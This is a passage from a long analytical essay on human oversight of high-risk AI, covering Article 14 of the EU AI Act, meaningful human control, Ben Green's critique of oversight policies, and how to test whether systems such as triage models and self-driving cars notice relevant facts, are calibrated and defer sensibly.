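Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that sort emergency patients by urgency. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

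These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law. They will have little effect on Patriot batteries or robotaxis, because the Act exempts military systems and leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle rules.

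The law covers an overseer's information, skill and authority quite well, but it is weaker on how much time she has and whether she has any reason to disagree. It sets no minimum share of errors that she must catch. Its approach to automation bias also looks optimistic, since the physicians in Pakistan had training in AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong.

*Meaningful human control* is a more demanding but vaguer idea. Suryana and colleagues explain that it emerged from the worry that autonomous weapons would do wrong and leave a responsibility gap. Governments have never agreed on a definition. The most influential philosophical account, published by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018, has two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant people's reasons for wanting it to act one way or another. The *tracing* condition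 requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands how it works and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does.

The Patriot battery in Kuwait failed on both counts, even though its crew launched the missile themselves. Everyone involved wanted to protect friendly aircraft, but the system did not respond to that aim. The crew also did not know about the misclassifications found in earlier tests, so they could not properly understand the system. A person at the controls is therefore not enough for meaningful control, and may not be necessary either. A driverless car could be under meaningful control with nobody watching it if it responded to the reasons of passengers and cyclists, and if someone who understood the car had accepted responsibility for letting it drive. Campaigners who want a person to approve every strike would probably not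 be satisfied with that, so the phrase may have broad support partly because parties interpret it differently.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight most of them require. His more serious charge is that the policies legitimise poor systems. An agency can buy a faulty algorithm, put an official in front of it, and assure the public that a human makes the decision. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor. After the fatal crash in Tempe, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

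Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its overseers can do their job, before adopting the system. The public should then have a chance to reject the system. He would thus give most of the oversight to institutions, which have months to examine a system, and rely less on officials with only minutes for each case.

The best reply to Green is that his evidence counts against untested oversight. Some judges improve on an algorithm, and people who are good at a task can do better with a machine than either does alone. A rule that demands *effective* oversight could also work against the agencies Green worries about. If a trial showed that a hospital's readers missed four out of five wrong suggestions, the vendor could hardly claim that they were overseeing its product effectively. Without the rule, the vendor would not have to make that claim.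 An overseer can also be useful without catching individual errors. She may miss one misread mammogram but still notice that the system has been getting worse since last week's update, and switch it off.

This reply depends on someone measuring both the good and the harm that overseers do. A hospital can truthfully say that its nurse caught 30 of a model's errors last year, even if she also reversed 50 sound recommendations. As in the broken-leg case, her value depends on both numbers and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Article 14 does not require anyone to publish those numbers, and without them neither Green nor his critics can tell whether a hospital's overseer does more good than harm.

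## The competences such a system would need and how to test them

An overseer who reviews thousands of sound decisions is unlikely to catch the one that could kill someone, so it would help if the machine could flag its own doubtful cases. The accidents and missed emergencies in the earlier sections suggest that the machine would need five competences, and a system can have some of them without the others. ChatGPT Health, for example, registered the wheezing man's carbon dioxide level but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

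| Competence | Sign of its absence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the facts that matter, among everything else in a scene or record | A decisive fact has no effect, or an irrelevant one changes the answer | Scatter the decisive facts among irrelevant details |
| Knowing what those facts imply | The system reports a fact correctly, then acts as if it meant something else | Change one fact and check whether the decision changes as it should |
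| Recognising an unfamiliar situation, in which its past record is a poor guide | It is as confident in strange cases as in ordinary ones | Keep some kinds of situation out of its training, then present them |
| Choosing a safe default or deferring when it is not sure enough | It goes ahead when waiting would have cost little | Compare the harm done by acting, waiting and handing over |
| Giving reasons that people can check and contest | The decision stands after someone refutes the reason it depended on | Refute the reason and see what happens |

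None of the definitions mentions feeling or consciousness, so experiments can show whether a machine has these competences.

### Noticing facts and knowing what they imply

Engineers already distinguish seeing a scene from understanding it. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) use a standard model of situation awareness with three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. They compare two roads where a car's sensors find similar free space ahead. The car can reasonably use that space on a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane. But on a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons have ended, children may step out between parked cars, so the usual speed may be too high. Whether it is a weekday or a holiday also matters. Ullrich and colleagues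 think human drivers are still better at combining such cues.

To test a car on the second road, engineers could show it the same street twice, changing only the date from a school day to a holiday, and then repeat the test changing only the colour of the parked cars. The car should respond to the date but not the colour. Engineers need both tests because a car that always drove at 10 miles per hour would pass the colour test, and one that chose its speed at random would often pass the date test.

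When a car fails, the engineers also need to know which step went wrong. *A Framework for a Capability-driven Evaluation of Scenario Understanding* (Sohn, Reis and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing separately whether a model can identify what is in a scene, where it is, how it changes over time and what physical laws and traffic rules govern it. It adds anticipation, which draws on all four. A car might identify a bus and measure its distance correctly, yet fail to anticipate that a child will walk round the front of it.

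In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried a similar test with moral decisions. They gave cases to six language models and to members of the public. Each model and person had to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers.

The 12 cases in the first experiment came from published collections, which mostly left out irrelevant details and used words like "steal" that signal what is at stake. Four of the six models did better than people at picking out the relevant features, and no model did worse at any of the five tasks. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and left out loaded words. Three of the models then did worse than people at picking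 out the relevant features, and none did better. The decline was moderate, and it was largest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates imply that a judge would prefer its list of features to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

Kilov and colleagues set a demanding comparison by using the best of several human answers to each case. The models are also old now. GPT-4o had helped to rewrite the new cases, which may have favoured OpenAI's two models, neither of which did significantly worse than people. The judges rated professional philosophers no higher than other people, so either training in ethics does not help with such cases or the judges could not tell when it did. Still, the contrast between the experiments suggests that a tidy test question helps the model by leaving out irrelevant details, which a hospital record or a busy street would include.

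In February 2026, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, led by the philosopher Julia Haas, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of language models. As OKDiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* explains, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. A student who copies from a neighbour can do well in an exam without knowing the subject. A language model can likewise imitate moral reasoning without doing any, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

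The roadmap proposes testing models on unusual cases that they are unlikely to have met in training. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This resembles incest, but the moral considerations are different, so a model that condemned it as incest would be reacting to the resemblance. The roadmap also proposes tests that change one detail at a time. UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university of one of the roadmap's authors, gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party. Changing the day on which the lie is told should not change the model's judgement.

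Models can fail even simpler tests of whether they ignore irrelevant details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers, although the labels have no moral relevance. If a triage system were this sensitive, a patient's treatment might depend on how a programmer had labelled the options.

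Haas and colleagues acknowledge that moral competence is hard to test because moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life. A test can show whether a model responds to a family's wishes about a dying relative, but someone still has to decide how much those wishes should count. The researchers suggest that an international effort may be needed to develop tests for particular cultures. The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems have moral competence but that future ones might.

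### Calibration and unfamiliar cases

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. It should be right in 80% of the cases in which it reports 80% confidence. Testing this takes many cases with known answers, because a single wrong answer does not show that 80% was the wrong figure.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones, as people tend to be. In one set, the models guessed how long someone of a given age and sex would live and estimated the chance that the guess was close. On average, they gave a 34% chance of being within a year, but the chance was less than 10% according to official life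 tables.

This pattern is dangerous in a system that has to decide when to ask for help, because hard cases are the ones it most needs to hand over. The pattern may not be permanent. On the lifespan questions, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for models designed to reason at length before answering, and 15 for the others.

Some newer models do about as well as a person. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the average of

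(stated confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among four options and always reported 25% confidence would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, even though several of them gave a reasonable share of right answers. The human figure comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, so it shows little about people in general.

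A quarter of the questions were impossible for a model to answer, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on a certain day. The models generally reported about 25% confidence on these, which was sensible. But the kiosk question is obviously missing information, while a patient's message that leaves out her weak arm may look complete.

Good calibration in ordinary cases may also disappear in unfamiliar ones. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models have learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do, and that a model's self-assessment becomes less reliable when conditions change. The best results in ConfidenceBench suggest that the first claim is too strong. The loss of reliability under changed conditions is a serious safety problem, and the 23 missed psychiatric emergencies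 described earlier, all reported with high confidence, show how it might look.

Engineers could test whether a car recognises unfamiliar situations by removing every example of one, such as a police traffic break, from its training data and then staging it. They would have to count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose that one kilometre in a thousand is unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar kilometres and 1% of ordinary ones. Over 100,000 kilometres, it would flag 90 of the 100 unfamiliar kilometres and 999 ordinary ones. About eleven in twelve warnings would be false, and a car that stopped for each warning would stop about every 92 kilometres. Stopping that often might be tolerable in a city but dangerous on a motorway.

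### When to hand a case over

In 1970, C. K. Chow, an early researcher on pattern recognition, published a rule for when a system should decline to decide. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, set it out in its modern form. Let an error cost 1 and deferring cost *c*. If the system's most likely answer has a probability *p* of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Deferring is at least as good when this is *c* or more, so the system should

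defer if *p* ≤ 1 − *c*

If the loss from deferring is a twentieth of the loss from an error, *c* is 0.05 and the threshold is 95%. A system with a 97% chance of being right should act, because the expected loss from acting is 0.03. At 90% it should defer, because the expected loss from acting is 0.10.

The rule works only if *p* is accurate. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence in every case but is right in only 90% of them. Since 99% is above the threshold, the model never defers. Over 1,000 cases it makes 100 errors, at a cost of 100. Deferring all 1,000 cases would have cost 50. A test that checks only whether the software applies Chow's rule correctly would not detect this problem.

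A model's confidence has to be calibrated, and it also has to be higher in the cases the model gets right than in those it gets wrong. A model that reported 90% in every case and was right in 90% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify which 10% to hand over.

A model can have this second quality without the first. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Of the 87 that turned out to be clear and still open, it expected to solve about 54 and solved 9. Its probabilities were far too high, but they were some guide to which problems to try, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70.

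Mathematical research is not safety-critical, but a hospital could use the same kind of information. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that Chow's rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. If a hospital finds from its records that a model is right 96% of the time when it reports 99.9% confidence and 85% of the time when it reports less, the hospital can let the model act only when it reports 99.9%. The hospital would have to keep checking, because new patients or a new version of the model could change both figures.

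The expected harm from deferring, *c*, must include the chance that the person who receives the case gets it wrong. If a nurse is wrong in 4% of the deferred cases, and the delay does 1% as much harm as an error, *c* is 0.05. But deferred cases tend to be hard, so using her error rate on all patients would probably underestimate *c*.

Some errors also do more harm than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to defer when the expected loss from acting is at least the loss from deferring. Suppose the loss is 100 for sending home a patient with a heart attack, 1 for keeping a healthy patient overnight and 0.5 for asking a specialist. If a model puts the chance of a heart attack at 2%, the expected loss is 2 for sending the patient home and 0.98 for keeping her in, so it should ask the specialist. If it puts the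 chance at 60%, the expected loss from keeping her in is only 0.4, so it should do that without asking. No single confidence threshold would get both decisions right, because the system should ask when it is 98% sure that she is healthy and act when it is only 60% sure that she is having a heart attack.

A car about to hit someone cannot wait for human advice, so it needs a default action that is safe enough without it. Stopping is a good default on a quiet street but a very dangerous one on a level crossing. A Cruise taxi dragged a woman along the road during a manoeuvre meant to be cautious. Engineers should therefore test the default action as thoroughly as ordinary driving, by interrupting a simulated car at thousands of moments and counting the injuries the default causes, including to people behind the car.

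### When a fixed rule beats judgement

A car may do best to stop for every school bus that has its lights flashing and stop arm out, without judging whether the bus is loading. Suppose that a car meets 10,000 such buses and that 500 of them are not loading, perhaps because the driver has forgotten to switch the signals off. Suppose also that passing a loading bus does 10,000 times as much expected harm as waiting needlessly, the ratio used earlier. A car that always stops waits needlessly 500 times. A car that judges each bus and is right 99% of the time waits needlessly only 5 times, but it passes 95 loading buses, which does as much expected harm as 950,000 needless waits.

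Better judgement would not easily close this gap. Perfect judgement would save 500 waits, but one mistaken pass does as much harm as 10,000 waits. To do better than the fixed rule, the car would have to pass fewer than one loading bus in about 190,000. Even a very small doubt therefore justifies stopping, and a system that tries to resolve the doubt takes a risk for almost no benefit. A child who steps off the bus can also rely on a rule that cars always follow, but she cannot see how confident a car is.

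The rule depends on the car detecting the signals. The car in Austin in January 2026 could not determine whether they were active, so a rule about active signals would not have settled what it should do. A simpler rule would have the car wait for any stationary school bus in the road, but it might then wait all night behind one that the driver had parked. A sensible exception would let the car pass after two remote workers had separately confirmed that the signals were off. If the signals are initially as likely to be on as off and each worker is right 99% of the time, two such answers reduce the chance that they are on to about 0.01%, roughly the level at which passing becomes reasonable. That figure assumes that the workers' mistakes are independent, which they would not be if both were looking at the same blurred picture.

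Ullrich and colleagues think cars need to move away from "if this, then that" rules because the real world is too varied for them. This is probably right for most driving, where every choice has some drawback and there are many of the exceptions Dreyfus described. The argument is weaker where one action does little harm, the other may kill someone, and the cue is easy to define. Doctors can rarely rely on such simple rules. A hospital that admitted everyone with chest pain, for example, would soon have no beds for patients with heart attacks.

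### Reasons that people can check and contest

People can check a reason if they can compare it with a record of what happened, and they can contest it if showing that it is false can change the decision. Engineers could check Waymo's explanation for the school-bus incidents by looking for the point at which the software had treated a waiting car as an obstruction. An explanation such as "The system assessed the risk as acceptable" would have given them no specific event to look for.

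A language model can produce reasons for almost any decision, so a test has to establish whether the decision depends on those reasons. Suppose a model gives a patient low priority for an operation and cites two missed appointments. The examiner first asks which facts, if different, would change the recommendation, and the model names the missed appointments. The examiner then adds a letter showing that the hospital had cancelled both. If the model keeps the recommendation and offers a new reason, the recommendation probably never depended on the appointments.

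The examiner should also raise false or irrelevant objections. A model that changed its decision after every objection would pass the first part of the test, but it would then give priority to the most persistent patients.

Most moral tests of language models examine something easier than these competences. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for focusing on whether a model's verdicts match people's. Kilov and colleagues compare this with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. In *MoReBench*, Chiu et al. (2026) evaluate a model's reasoning, not just its verdict. They found that scores on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict how well a model reasoned about moral questions. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model that scores well in mathematics will give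 good reasons for a decision about a patient.

### Proving that a rare failure is rare

Tests of separate competences are useful partly because a direct test of safety takes so long. Suppose that a car causes *r* deaths per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* reaches 3. If no death occurs over that distance, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*. The distance they need is

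miles without a failure ≈ 3 / failure rate

For a rate of one death per 100 million miles, slightly better than the American average, this comes to 300 million miles. Waymo's cars would take almost three years to drive that far at their late 2025 rate of two million miles a week.

A safe car could still fail the test through bad luck. A car half as deadly as the standard would have a 22% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, and even one a tenth as deadly would have only a 74% chance. After a single death, the distance needed rises to about 474 million miles. Engineers would also have to decide in advance which deaths to count, since a car can be involved in a fatal crash while stationary and not at fault.

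Software changes make the problem worse. If a company replaced its software every three months, each version would drive about 26 million miles, less than a tenth of the distance it needed. The company could add up the miles from all versions, but only by assuming that no update made the cars more dangerous. That assumption is risky, as Waymo's August 2025 release showed when it introduced the school-bus fault.

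The same arithmetic applies to medicine. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of its responses to textbook emergencies right, but those responses covered only four conditions. Even if each had concerned a different patient, they would rule out only a miss rate above about 2.3%.

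Counting more common warning signs, such as illegal passes of loading school buses, takes much less time. To show that a car illegally passes fewer than one loading bus in 2,000, engineers need about 6,000 encounters with no illegal pass, and they can discover that it fails without a child being hurt. Showing that it passes fewer than one in 190,000 would take 570,000 such encounters, or eleven years at 1,000 a week, so for that stricter standard they would have to rely on simulations and on inspecting the software.

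Simulations can supply billions of miles of driving, but only in situations that somebody thought to include or that a program could generate from its inputs. If nobody in a simulation is ever trapped under a car, testers cannot learn from it what the software does when somebody is. Smith's worry about where the list of possible worlds comes from therefore applies to the test as well as to the car.

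### Which views the tests could satisfy

Someone who judges decision-makers by their results could accept good performance on the first four competences as evidence of safety, if it predicts fewer deaths. She would care much less about the test of reasons in driving, where crashes can be counted. That test would matter more to her in Moor's fuzzy cases, where nobody can tell from the outcome whether a decision was right.

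For those who think machines calculate but do not judge, the most important test uses situations kept out of training, because Smith predicted that reckoning would fail there. A machine that kept passing this test would undermine his practical warning, but passing it or any of the other four tests would not show that the machine cared about the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about moral competence. If the term covers only agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models lack moral competence, however appropriate their answers look.

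Arguments that judging people requires empathy make different demands, and a machine could meet only some of them by itself. Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception requires attention to how a person differs from others, and caution when much is uncertain. The tests of noticing, implication, unfamiliarity and deferral could show that a machine provides both, and the test of reasons could show that a person's appeal makes a difference. Kidder and colleagues also want someone to make the effort to see the case from the side of the person being judged. A machine could meet that demand only by deferring to a human who had time to listen.

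None of the tests could satisfy people who think it wrong in itself for a machine to decide whom to kill. Sparrow's objection is partly different because it is strongest where a weapon's trials did not resemble the war, and tests of deferral might keep the weapon out of such conditions. People who object on grounds of dignity might accept a weapon that referred every decision to kill to a person with time to refuse, but only because the machine would no longer be making that decision.
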